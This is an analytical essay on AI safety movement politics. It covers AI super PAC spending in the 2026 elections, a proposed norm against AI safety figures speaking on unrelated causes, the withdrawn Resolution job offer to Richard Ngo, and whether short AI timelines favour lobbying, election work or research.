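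| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts won |

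Leading the Future's side lost three of its four races here, including by far the most expensive one. Part of the $4.8 million for Graham came from a separate group that supports data centers. Public First got the result it wanted in Colorado and Nebraska but not in Florida or Alabama. In all seven races, a network's success probably depended most on which party it had helped. Six of the seven Republicans lost, whether AI money supported or opposed them.

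South Carolina is the best evidence that industry money can backfire. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. A poll in the last week had the two tied, and Andrews won by about four points. But Republicans also lost in Kansas, where AI groups had spent just $81,000 on the incumbent, so the national mood may have been enough to defeat Graham too.

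The polling on voters' motives is ambiguous. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a survey in *AISN #85* in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Even more said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and voters who named several factors might have voted the same way without one of them. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI generally didn't decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures.

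Voters rejected data centers in 40 of those 41 ballot measures, as Stan reports, which was the clearest result of the night. But it is little evidence that voters are worried about extinction, since they may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Yudkowsky's essay had also warned that keeping data centers out of one state won't stop dangerous AI.

### Why win rates say little

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, as had all of Public First's candidates except Bores. A donor might conclude that both networks were very good at winning elections.

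A better explanation for the AI super PACs' wins is that they often backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Three of Leading the Future's early successes were in Republican primaries for safe Republican seats, where the nominee was almost certain to reach Congress. A super PAC that spends $200,000 supporting a popular incumbent may earn her gratitude, which is useful to a lobbyist, but it doesn't deserve credit for her victory.

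Tech Influence Watch tries to separate these cases by counting a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as only leaning toward one party, as White explains in *Election results*. Fairshake's spokesman claimed success in about 92% of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to helping candidates who lost.

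Even less AI money went to races that could decide control of Congress. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's cautious strategy protected its record but gave it little chance to change who won. Hashim calls South Carolina the only competitive race it entered, though Sataua's list of close contests also includes Montana and Florida.

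Low win rates can mislead as well. Public First got the result it wanted in only two of its four races in the table, but both of its losing candidates were Republicans running in a terrible year for Republicans. Its money helped Rhett Marques win the nomination, and that same help counted as a success in the primary and as a failure in November. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favor AI and data center regulation, won all six of its races, but six would be too few to show much even if all had been close.

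A donor wants to know how each race would have gone without the money. She could find pairs of similar districts, one with heavy AI spending and one with none, and compare how far each candidate ran ahead of the party's usual vote. She would still have to account for super PACs' tendency to choose promising candidates. No published scorecard does this, so the size of the money's effect on votes remains unknown.

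Its effect on politicians may be easier to see, which is what Eliosoff cared about. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress rests largely on fear, which its losses have weakened. Hashim expects members to fear the AI industry's super PACs less, too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did backing both parties keep AI nonpartisan?

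The networks supported candidates from both parties. By mid-October, Leading the Future had helped more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, contrary to the stereotype, safety groups supported the Republican and industry groups supported the Democrat. Public First spent $857,000 trying to unseat a Democratic congressman, which is evidence against the claim that AI safety is a front for the Democratic Party.

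Spending on attack ads was much more lopsided. Rouhandeh found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Their largest target was Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio who had recently sponsored a bill to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. Husted lost, but the skeptics deserve little credit in a race where crypto groups spent $64 million supporting him.

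Some safety advocates openly wanted Democrats to claim the issue as their own. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should step in "boldly". But her group also opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. BOLD PAC, the Hispanic caucus committee that had helped defeat Flynn, publicly defended Representative Jimmy Gomez of California against Guardrails.

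The parties were already moving apart for reasons largely unrelated to super PACs. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who traces the change to Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires appeared behind the president. Scherer thinks Trump's hostility to AI rules then reinforced the change. This resembles the climate case, in which cues from political leaders mattered more than anything activists did.

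Rouhandeh's scores for members of Congress suggest that the parties are still only partly split over AI. On a scale from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), positions on AI as a whole were mostly mixed within each party, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The safety of advanced models could stay out of the partisan fight for a while even if data centers don't, but only if voters and politicians treat the two as separate issues, which campaign ads about "Data Center Darline" do little to encourage.

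Kleinman's claim about red and blue states therefore needs qualifying. When a Democrat who attacks data centers wins in South Carolina, the cause has succeeded in a Republican state without persuading a Republican politician. Spending on both parties gave safety groups an answer to the charge of partisanship and probably preserved some of their access to politicians, but it couldn't keep their Republican candidates in office. It may also have annoyed some Democrats, including Moskowitz, who won despite Public First's campaign for his opponent and will sit in the new majority.

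The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, and he expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. Enacting it would still take four Republican votes and Trump's signature. Public First can at least approach Ricketts as a group that helped him. Other Republican senators may be more likely to remember the $9 million in attacks on their party.

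## Speaking on other causes: the single-cause rule and a withdrawn job offer

Many people in the AI safety movement post their opinions online, often about subjects far from AI. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, asked them to stop posting about other subjects. In the same year, the research organization Resolution withdrew a job offer to Richard Ngo because of political opinions he had expressed in public. Ngo had earlier called the movement "structurally power-seeking".

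### The astronomer and the asteroid

The essay gives the hypothetical example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it. Between appearances, she tweets constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare for zoning. They will start to think of the asteroid as one more political cause.

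The author accepts that the movement has to engage in some politics, because asking governments to restrict chips or sign treaties with rivals is political. The essay calls this "load-bearing politics" and everything else "hobby politics", including the Middle East, immigration, feminism and whether San Francisco should build more housing. The author argues that commenting on these subjects reduces the movement's credibility with people who don't already agree with it, and that everyone who works on AI safety shares that credibility.

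Because the whole field shares the damage, people have too little reason to hold back. A researcher who posts about immigration gets all the satisfaction of winning the argument, but if the damage fell evenly on the roughly 1,100 people in the field, she would bear less than a thousandth of it. Climate activists have had this problem. In 2023, the German branch of Fridays for Future, the youth movement that Greta Thunberg started, had to distance itself from posts about Gaza on the movement's international account.

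The essay proposes three rules:

1. Organizations should take no position on anything except AI safety, and should endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety.
2. The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
3. The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

American charities already have to follow part of the first rule, since they may not endorse candidates. The second rule would change more, because the author mainly complains about leading figures' Twitter accounts. Recent events best support the third rule, since Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. The essay's evidence is mostly about climate change, where activists' other causes probably mattered less than party leaders and industry money.

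The zoning example also combines two different harms. The astronomer's tweets about zoning would make her seem less worried, but they would not make her look partisan, because zoning reform has supporters and opponents in both parties. Tweets about immigration could make her seem both less worried and partisan.

Speaking on other causes is more likely to make people doubt a danger when they can't check it for themselves. An oncologist can tweet about zoning without making anyone doubt that cancer is real, because almost everyone knows somebody who has had it. People who can't judge the technical arguments about AI rely more on whether the experts act as if they believe those arguments.

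### How much of the audience is left?

The author wrote in reply to a reader that talking about unrelated subjects pushes away anyone who doesn't agree with you on everything, which is most people. Simple arithmetic seems to support this. Suppose a speaker gives her opinions on immigration, abortion and policing to 1,000 people, and half of them disagree with her on each issue. If people's views on the three issues are unrelated, 500 agree with her first opinion, 250 with the first two, and 125, or one in eight, with all three.

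In reality, someone's view on immigration is a good clue to their view on policing. Suppose the audience contains 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and the speaker always takes the usual Democratic position. On each issue, 80% of the Democrats and 20% of the Republicans agree with her. Half the audience still disagrees with her each time, but now it is mostly the same people. The table assumes that views are independent within each party.

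| Opinions given | Agree with all, if views are unrelated | Agree with all, if views follow party | Democrats among them | Republicans among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Two | 250 | 340 | 320 | 20 |
| Three | 125 | 260 | 256 | 4 |

Correlation more than doubles the number of people who agree with everything, from 125 to 260, but nearly all of them belong to one party. A movement that needs 60 votes in the Senate should prefer the smaller group, which would be evenly split between the parties, though a columnist looking for subscribers might be happy with the larger one.

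Most of the loss also comes from the first opinion. The speaker loses 400 of the 500 Republicans when she gives it, and only another 16 when she gives the third. A researcher who has never posted about politics therefore has the most to lose, and someone already known as a partisan loses little by posting again.

Holding views from both parties doesn't solve the problem. If the speaker takes the Democratic position on two issues and the Republican position on the third, the group that agrees with her every time is more mixed, but it has only 80 people (64 Democrats and 16 Republicans).

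All this assumes that people stop listening to anyone they disagree with, which is far too pessimistic. Suppose instead that each disagreement carries a one in ten chance that a listener stops trusting the speaker about AI. After three Democratic opinions, she keeps the trust of 94% of the Democrats and 78% of the Republicans. If the chance is one in two, she keeps 73% and 22%. The essay doesn't estimate this chance, so it doesn't establish whether hobby politics would do minor or severe harm to her credibility on AI.

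### Are the other causes really separate?

One reader objected that many people in the movement trace AI risk and other social problems to the same root, people's failure to coordinate. AI companies race because none of them thinks it can safely stop alone, and a city can run short of homes because each neighborhood wants the new buildings elsewhere. Another reader expected AI to produce a dictatorship before it killed everyone, and thought the movement should worry much more about concentrated power.

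The second objection is stronger. A housing law would do nothing to slow an AI race, even if both problems have the same structure. But if dictatorship is a step on the way to catastrophe, then opposing it is part of preventing that catastrophe, and so meets the essay's own standard.

The essay doesn't say how to decide such cases. One possible test is whether changing the policy would itself change the risk. Selling advanced AI chips to Gulf states passes, although it is also a question about the Middle East. San Francisco's housing shortage almost certainly fails. Democratic erosion passes only if one accepts the argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, so people will still disagree about that case.

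Silence can also mislead. A Republican aide who knows nothing about an AI researcher's politics may guess from her profession and Berkeley address that she is a Democrat, and because the movement has so few conservatives, the aide will usually be right. The author concedes that outsiders don't distinguish rationalists from ordinary liberals, whatever rationalists think of themselves. A quiet movement will therefore still look left-wing unless it has some visible conservatives, so the third rule is as important as the second. Silence can hurt relations inside the movement too, if a colleague with family in a war zone takes it for indifference.

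Another reader offered two activists as test cases for the essay's argument. The reader thought Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate change for other causes. By contrast, the reader said, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, posts about nearly everything, yet nobody doubts that he cares about software freedom or the climate. The author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause for no benefit, and pointed to his 2019 resignation as president of the Free Software Foundation, which followed an outcry over his remarks about a victim of Jeffrey Epstein.

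The author thought people in AI safety were more likely to repeat Stallman's mistake than Thunberg's, because they know they are good at technical questions, assume they must be good at everything else, and conclude they can get away with being annoying or hurtful. But Stallman's case is ambiguous evidence. He lost his position over his remarks, but free software already ran most of the world's servers and continued to. It had many other leaders by then, and companies wanted to use it. AI safety rules have no such commercial appeal, so the movement may be less able to survive an unpopular leader.

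The essay also covers only the drawbacks of writing about other subjects. Many people first read about AI risk on blogs that were mostly about something else. Scott Alexander writes about psychiatry, politics and many other subjects, and if he had written only about AI, most of his readers might never have found him. This is a good reason to exempt a few popular writers from the rule, but it doesn't apply to a policy researcher whose tweets about Gaza reach mainly her friends and a few congressional aides.

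### The offer to Richard Ngo

The essay recommends a voluntary norm. Ngo's case raised the harder question of whether an employer should reject someone for breaking such a norm.

Resolution, previously called Sequent, is a new and unusually well-funded organization that hopes to use AI to automate much of the work of aligning more powerful AI. Its listed founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it has received $160 million from Coefficient, the movement's largest funder. That is about 40% of Coefficient's estimated spending on AI safety in 2025.

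Ngo described the withdrawn offer in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong. Resolution offered him a job as a staff research scientist in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how minds and goal-directed systems work. He would have worked independently and managed no one. After signing the offer, he told Hoogland about a political reading course he ran, and suggested running it again before he joined so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. He expected Hoogland and Murfet to raise concerns, perhaps by asking him not to run it, but they withdrew the offer instead.

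Irving later told Ngo that he was more worried about Ngo's tweets than about the course. According to Ngo, Irving wanted to hire academics who were new to alignment and feared that the tweets would put them off. Ngo got no sense that any particular candidate had complained. Irving also said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

Ngo says the course covers racial differences in IQ, the feminization of academia and anti-white racism, as well as rationalist writing and ideas inspired by the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. He says the only thread Irving cited was about different views of nationhood, and several LessWrong users found it mild. Another user looked through Ngo's recent activity and found reposts about "race realism", the belief that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence, and about the "Great Replacement", a far-right theory that elites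 are deliberately replacing white populations through immigration.

Much of the argument that followed was about an account whose posts disparaged black people and other groups. Ngo said he believed he had reposted it only once and had not endorsed the account as a whole. He called its posts exaggerated and distasteful, though he thought many contained some important truth, and he declined to call them reprehensible.

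Irving, Hoogland and Murfet did not comment under Ngo's post, and Resolution doesn't appear to have published an account. Its reasons are therefore known only from Ngo, whose offer it withdrew. He seems to have tried to be fair, and praised Resolution for making the offer when it already had some idea that he was controversial.

Readers disagreed about whether the worry over recruits was sincere. One thought it was an excuse to exclude a political enemy. Another answered that people who wanted to exclude Ngo for his politics would not have made the offer. The first replied that they hadn't read the course when they made it. Ngo's account is consistent with both explanations.

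### Recruitment, trust and open inquiry

A research organization can reasonably consider how other potential hires will react to a colleague. One commenter asked readers to imagine that God told Resolution exactly how many good researchers would refuse to work with Ngo. If the number were high enough, turning him down would be sensible, whatever one thought of his opinions.

That number depends on how scarce good candidates are. Suppose Resolution wants 20 theorists besides Ngo, and hiring him would put off six good candidates. If it has 60 to choose from, it can still fill every post, and it loses only the difference in quality between those six and their replacements. If it has 25, one post stays empty. Agent foundations is a tiny specialty, so each refusal could matter. But Irving was reportedly thinking of academics from other fields, where the supply is much larger.

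Some commenters thought Ngo's opinions were a legitimate concern in themselves. Alignment research involves philosophical and moral judgment, so a manager might trust someone's judgment less after reading his views on race. Others pointed out that people outside the disparaged groups find it easier to discuss such posts calmly. A black researcher deciding whether to join might not care how politely Ngo behaves at work if she suspects he doubts her ability.

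Another commenter separated hiring Ngo from talking to him. Hiring him might do more harm than good if other researchers had sensible reasons to stay away, even if he did excellent research and treated everyone well. Resolution could still read his work and invite him to discuss it.

Ngo's main reply was that leaders of research organizations have a duty to protect open inquiry. He said the decision would not make him any quieter, but that decisions like it make it risky for younger and less wealthy researchers to follow the evidence. A graduate student who sees a well-known researcher lose a job offer over his tweets will be careful without being told. Resolution's size makes this worse. If a small group rejects her, she can apply elsewhere, but a well-funded organization that hires a large part of the field can set the standard for everyone.

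Ngo also thinks that controversial subjects are directly relevant to AI. In a message to Resolution, he argued that colonialism is probably the best example of more capable groups disempowering less capable ones, and that people would discuss AI takeover less vaguely if they were less afraid to analyze colonialism honestly. He believes that understanding why universities have been slow to take advanced AI seriously requires understanding how they have changed over the last century.

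These are good reasons to study history and institutions, but weaker reasons to hire someone regardless of what he posts. Ngo himself mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who has written about the Spanish conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover, so at least some of this work can be done without breaking a taboo. Ngo's reposts about immigration and crime are much less obviously connected to the theory of minds.

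He also argued that intellectual taboos do more harm than people expect. He thinks they are why nearly all intellectuals failed to foresee the populist upheavals of the last decade. Effective altruists were similarly surprised by the USAID cuts, but forecasting those cuts would not have required taking a position on race.

Ngo suggested that hiring a right-winger would have gained Resolution political capital, because the Trump administration dislikes standard EA views more than it dislikes his, but he told Resolution not to give this argument much weight. Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's lobbyist, shows that a Republican background can be useful, but his value comes from two decades of relationships in the Senate. As one commenter pointed out, Ngo's opinions are not those of a typical Republican voter, and an organization that wanted more conservatives could hire religious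 or populist ones.

Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, was sometimes uneasy about Ngo's politics but also worried about what the decision revealed. Raemon argued that an organization that can't talk to people like Ngo is implicitly excluding about half of America, and that original research requires thinking things that others find uncomfortable. Another commenter estimated that Resolution would lose at most 10% of its candidates, since AI researchers mostly lean left. Both may be right, because the commenter was counting only people likely to apply, not the whole country as Raemon was.

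The left-leaning pool of candidates also undermines the promise to treat left-wing posts the same way. Suppose an employer rejects anyone whose politics would put off more than a tenth of its recruits. If most recruits lean left, a strongly worded right-wing post is much more likely to cross that line than an equally strong left-wing one. The employer can apply its rule consistently and still reject far more conservatives. It could avoid this by judging the post itself, for example by refusing to hire people who insult any racial group, but it would then have to defend a moral standard instead of pointing to recruits' reactions.

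Ngo expects AI alignment to become central to struggles over power, and his experience makes him doubt that an organization that gives in to vague worries about recruits will stand up to governments or companies. But one hiring decision is weak evidence of how an organization would respond to that pressure. The same founders might be willing to anger a rival over a dangerous project and still decide that this fight wasn't worth having.

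Resolution handled the timing badly in any case, because Ngo's tweets were public and its staff could have read them before making an offer. It could also have tried a compromise. When Ngo learned of its concerns, he offered to leave Resolution out of his Twitter profile and to discuss other ways to limit the risk, though he also said he would not hold the founders to their commitment.

Resolution still managed to recruit an agent foundations team later. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that he joined with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. The dispute didn't stop these well-known theorists from joining, but nobody knows whether any of them would have refused to work alongside Ngo. Gillen writes that their joining was not meant as a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution. He was worried about research that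 might make AI more capable, not about politics, but colleagues who disagree about race or immigration could use a similar disclaimer.

### Older disputes about candor

Ngo compared his recent years to the experience of an imagined medieval monk in Scott Alexander's 2017 essay *Kolmogorov Complicity and the Parable of Lightning*. The monk learns that God doesn't exist and goes slightly crazy while he rebuilds his beliefs. Ngo thought he had avoided the craziness but had lashed out more than he now thinks he should have.

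The title refers to Andrei Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician who stayed on good terms with Stalin's government. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had recently recommended him as a model for people with dangerous opinions, who could keep quiet in public and do good work where they were free to. Alexander objected with the example of a government that requires everyone to believe that lightning comes after thunder. The rule seems harmless because hardly anyone cares about the order, but a bright physics student will notice that light travels faster than sound, and the authorities will have to silence her or start rejecting parts of physics. One false belief needs others to protect it, and the rule does the most harm to curious, honest people.

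Even so, Alexander suggested that people follow the rules in public, build private networks where they could talk freely, and warn younger people about what they shouldn't say. This lets people keep thinking, but private networks can be more one-sided than a public forum, as Raemon later found.

Alexander soon learned that other people's comments could affect his own credibility. A discussion board for his readers had a weekly thread for culture-war arguments. Critics blamed him for the worst comments that strangers posted there, and some harassed him. In 2019 he announced that the thread had moved to a new, separate board at his request. Banning the subject altogether would also have ended many civil discussions.

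The next dispute involved Robin Hanson, the economist who advised people to pull policy ropes sideways. In 2020, the effective altruism group in Munich invited him to give a talk, then canceled it because of his writing on other subjects, including blog posts about rape that many readers found repellent. EA Munich explained that it often introduced newcomers to effective altruism, and that people might link Hanson's statements to the movement. The organizers also doubted that they could moderate a discussion of controversial issues well. They wrote that even if Hanson was only posing hypotheticals, people often take hypotheticals as recommendations.

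Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joined a meeting with the organizers afterwards. He reported that they had mostly feared outsiders, such as protesters who might disrupt the event as others had disrupted talks by the philosopher Peter Singer. Those who spoke said they would have enjoyed hearing Hanson. One organizer said a possible partner group had refused to work with them if they hosted him. As at Resolution, people who might have tolerated the speaker themselves worried about how others would react.

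Critics feared that each cancellation would encourage more threats and make other groups timid. *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*, by an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism writing in a personal capacity, was more sympathetic to the organizers, partly because its author had once faced a similar decision about a speaker. Defenders also pointed out that effective altruists host hundreds of talks a year and hardly anyone is both as controversial as Hanson and as close to the movement.

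Both choices can drive people away. A newcomer who looks Hanson up before the talk may find his posts about rape and never come back. Someone who values open debate may leave because of the cancellation. People who object to the cancellation tend to write long posts about it, while the newcomers usually just stop coming, so a group that judges by the complaints it receives will underestimate how many newcomers it has lost.

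A more serious dispute followed in January 2023, when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, apologized for an email he wrote in 1996. In it he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting, but critics objected that his apology left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email.

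On the EA Forum, one person argued that the movement's great strength was its ability to judge research on its merits, however uncomfortable, and that losing this would be worse than losing Oxford or a donor. Another replied that even if the genetics research Bostrom's defenders cited were sound, it would not restore the confidence of staff, partners and a university, which he needed as a director. The distinction between being right and keeping others' confidence also fits Ngo's case, although a director represents an institution far more than an independent researcher does.

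Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The email was probably not the main reason, because the philosophy faculty had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020.

Zack Davis, a longtime LessWrong user, has accused two leading rationalists, Yudkowsky and Alexander, of giving up their own principles about language when the subject was gender. He makes this case in a series of essays that includes *Agreeing With Stalin in Ways That Exhibit Generally Rationalist Principles* (2024). In 2008 Yudkowsky taught that a good category groups things that really resemble each other, which helps people make predictions. Alexander argued in 2014 that people may draw the boundaries of gender in whatever way does the most good, and in 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that people who object to someone's choice of pronouns are not thereby defending truth. Davis believes both men would have rejected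 such arguments on a less sensitive topic, and that they were protecting themselves politically.

Yudkowsky clarified in 2020 that some ways of drawing categories are worse than others. By Davis's account, he also defended publicly agreeing with powerful people where one sincerely does agree. Davis answers that this still misleads readers, because they see the agreements but not what the writer left out. Hanson made nearly the same complaint about Bryan Caplan in 2007.

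Davis can show tension between what the two men wrote at different times, but that doesn't establish their motives. They may simply believe, as many people do, that they can be kind about pronouns without sacrificing accuracy. Davis's complaint also differs from Ngo's. Ngo wants to be able to speak without losing work, while Davis wants leaders who do speak to say everything they think.

If Yudkowsky and Alexander had followed the single-cause rule and never written about gender, they would have avoided this criticism. But communities with transgender members can't avoid the subject entirely. Conference organizers, for example, have to decide what goes on name badges, and members will want to know why they chose as they did.

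## Whether short timelines make political attention too expensive

Political work takes time even when it doesn't damage the movement's credibility. Some people who expect dangerous AI within a few years conclude that they can no longer spare that time. Others expect AI just as soon but conclude that they should do more political work, because only governments could still slow AI companies down.

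### Four claims about time

The belief that AI will arrive soon supports at least four claims about politics:

- Attention is scarcer, because fewer working months remain.
- Slow political investments will pay off too late.
- Today's officeholders will make the important decisions, so offending them costs more.
- Who holds office matters more, because so few officeholders will have a say.

Scarce time alone doesn't favor research over politics. If AI arrives in two years, a month is a twenty-fourth of a researcher's remaining time, whether she spends it on a congressional race or a research paper. With less time for everything, she should drop whatever does the least good, which may or may not be the race.

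Short timelines make slow investments less valuable, and not only in politics. A donor who helps a 30-year-old win a city council seat, hoping she will reach the Senate by 45, gets nothing if transformative AI arrives in 2028. The same is true of a funder who starts an eight-year research program. But some junior offices produce results quickly. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores were state legislators when they worked on SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

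The worry about offending officeholders is mostly about Donald Trump, who will be president until January 2029. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, he is the only president who can order a slowdown in time, and a group that his staff refuse to meet can't wait for a friendlier president. That's a good reason not to attack him over unrelated matters, but also a reason to do more political work of other kinds, such as briefing his advisers.

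But if one president will make the decisions, replacing a reckless president with a careful one could be worth more than anything else the movement does. The importance of who holds office is therefore a reason to campaign more, while the other three claims all favor fewer campaigns. Believing that timelines are short gives people reason both to stay on good terms with those in power and to try harder to replace them.

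Whether short timelines favor election work depends partly on the election calendar. In 2024, someone who expected AI in 2027 had a strong reason to care who won the presidency. As of December 2026, the next presidential election is almost two years away. If AI arrives in 2027, it will matter enormously who is president, but no campaign can change who that is. Short timelines favor work on the 2028 election only if AI arrives after the winner takes office in January 2029.

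### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a small group can spend the next year either lobbying people already in office or working on the 2028 election. The table shows how much good each would do, in arbitrary units, depending on when AI arrives.

| Work | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying present officeholders | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Work on the 2028 election | 0 | 10 | 4 |

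Lobbying loses value over time because officeholders leave and their successors may repeal what they did. Election work has no value if AI arrives before the winner takes office, and it is most valuable if AI arrives during the winner's first term.

If the group gives the three periods chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, lobbying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.2, and election work is worth the same, 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2. Different beliefs about timing could make either option worth more than the other.

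| Chances (before 2029, 2029–2032, later) | Lobbying | Election work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Shorter timelines change which political option is best, but whether any of them is worth doing depends on what else the group could do with its year. Suppose safety research would be worth 6 whenever AI arrives. Research then beats both political options at the first set of chances, but on the shortest timelines lobbying beats research by 7.4 to 6. If research were instead worth 9 if AI arrives before 2029 and 6 if it arrives later, it would be worth 7.8 on the shortest timelines and narrowly beat lobbying. So someone who thinks short timelines make politics no longer worth the time needs to show that they raise the value of research by more than they raise the value of the best political option.

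The two political options can also complement each other. If lobbyists persuade the government to slow AI development, AI may arrive in 2030 instead of 2028, making the 2028 election matter more. In the example, moving a 0.1 probability of AI's arrival from the first period to the second raises the value of election work by 1.

### People and money

The example assumes that anyone can move a year of work from one task to another, but people have different skills. Jason Van Beek, the former Senate aide who lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, would probably not become a useful alignment theorist if timelines shortened. His best alternative may be another political job, so the movement loses less research when he lobbies than when a leading theorist spends her evenings arguing about a primary election.

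Donating money can take little attention. A researcher can donate to a candidate in ten minutes and go back to work, though choosing the candidate may take her much longer. She also gives up whatever else the money would have bought.

Some political work also produces results immediately. In June 2025, a weekend of analysis and phone calls helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. If the people involved had followed a rule against all political work, they would have saved a few days but might have lost the vote.

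Finally, returns usually diminish. A senator's first briefing on AI is worth more than the tenth, so an organization with 20 staff may do best to split them between lobbying and the election, even if one looks better on average.

### Does effort go further if AI arrives soon?

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the common assumption that people can do the most good in the scenarios where AI arrives soonest. The note, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean how much good a strategy does if AI arrives at a particular time. This corresponds to the values in the first table above and does not include how likely each arrival date is.

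There are two reasons to focus on short timelines. Fewer people would have a chance to work on the problem, so each person's work would matter more, and AI takeover is probably more likely, which leaves more risk to remove. But longer timelines give the movement time to grow and to understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that the EA community has grown 10–25% a year, and at 15% it would triple in eight years.

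Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Forethought therefore multiplies two quantities:

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

To estimate the second quantity, two contributors each guessed four probabilities, assuming AI hasn't taken over: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that enough people with good values have influence, and that those people think and bargain well enough to use it. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one contributor's guesses were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. For 2035, they were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27, about 1.3 times as much. The other contributor's results were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, but the ratio was similar at about 1.5.

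Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly manage this, because they can start immediately. It doubts that funders can, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well when new organizations have no time to hire and train people.

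These numbers could easily have been different. Forethought concedes that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, its contributors might have rated the future highest on short timelines. But the general point that urgency affects a lobbyist and a donor differently still holds.

Forethought expects support for candidates for state or junior national office to help mainly on 2035 or 2045 timelines, which give those candidates time to rise. It might make sense for lobbyists to concentrate on people now in power while some donors back younger politicians.

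The note is less convincing on abuse of power. It tentatively advises people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, to focus on timelines of around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on long timelines and so benefit from their work. But one of its contributors puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% on the 2027 timeline, 10% on the 2035 one and 7% on the 2045 one. If the risk is three times as large when AI comes early, people who worry about democratic erosion have a good reason to prepare for short timelines first.

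### How soon might AI arrive?

The evidence changed quickly in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If horizons kept doubling at that rate until the November 2028 election, they would reach about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

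Errors in measuring the horizons have a limited effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace the horizons grow by that much in about four months.

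A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easier to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the results were much weaker when METR tried some tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

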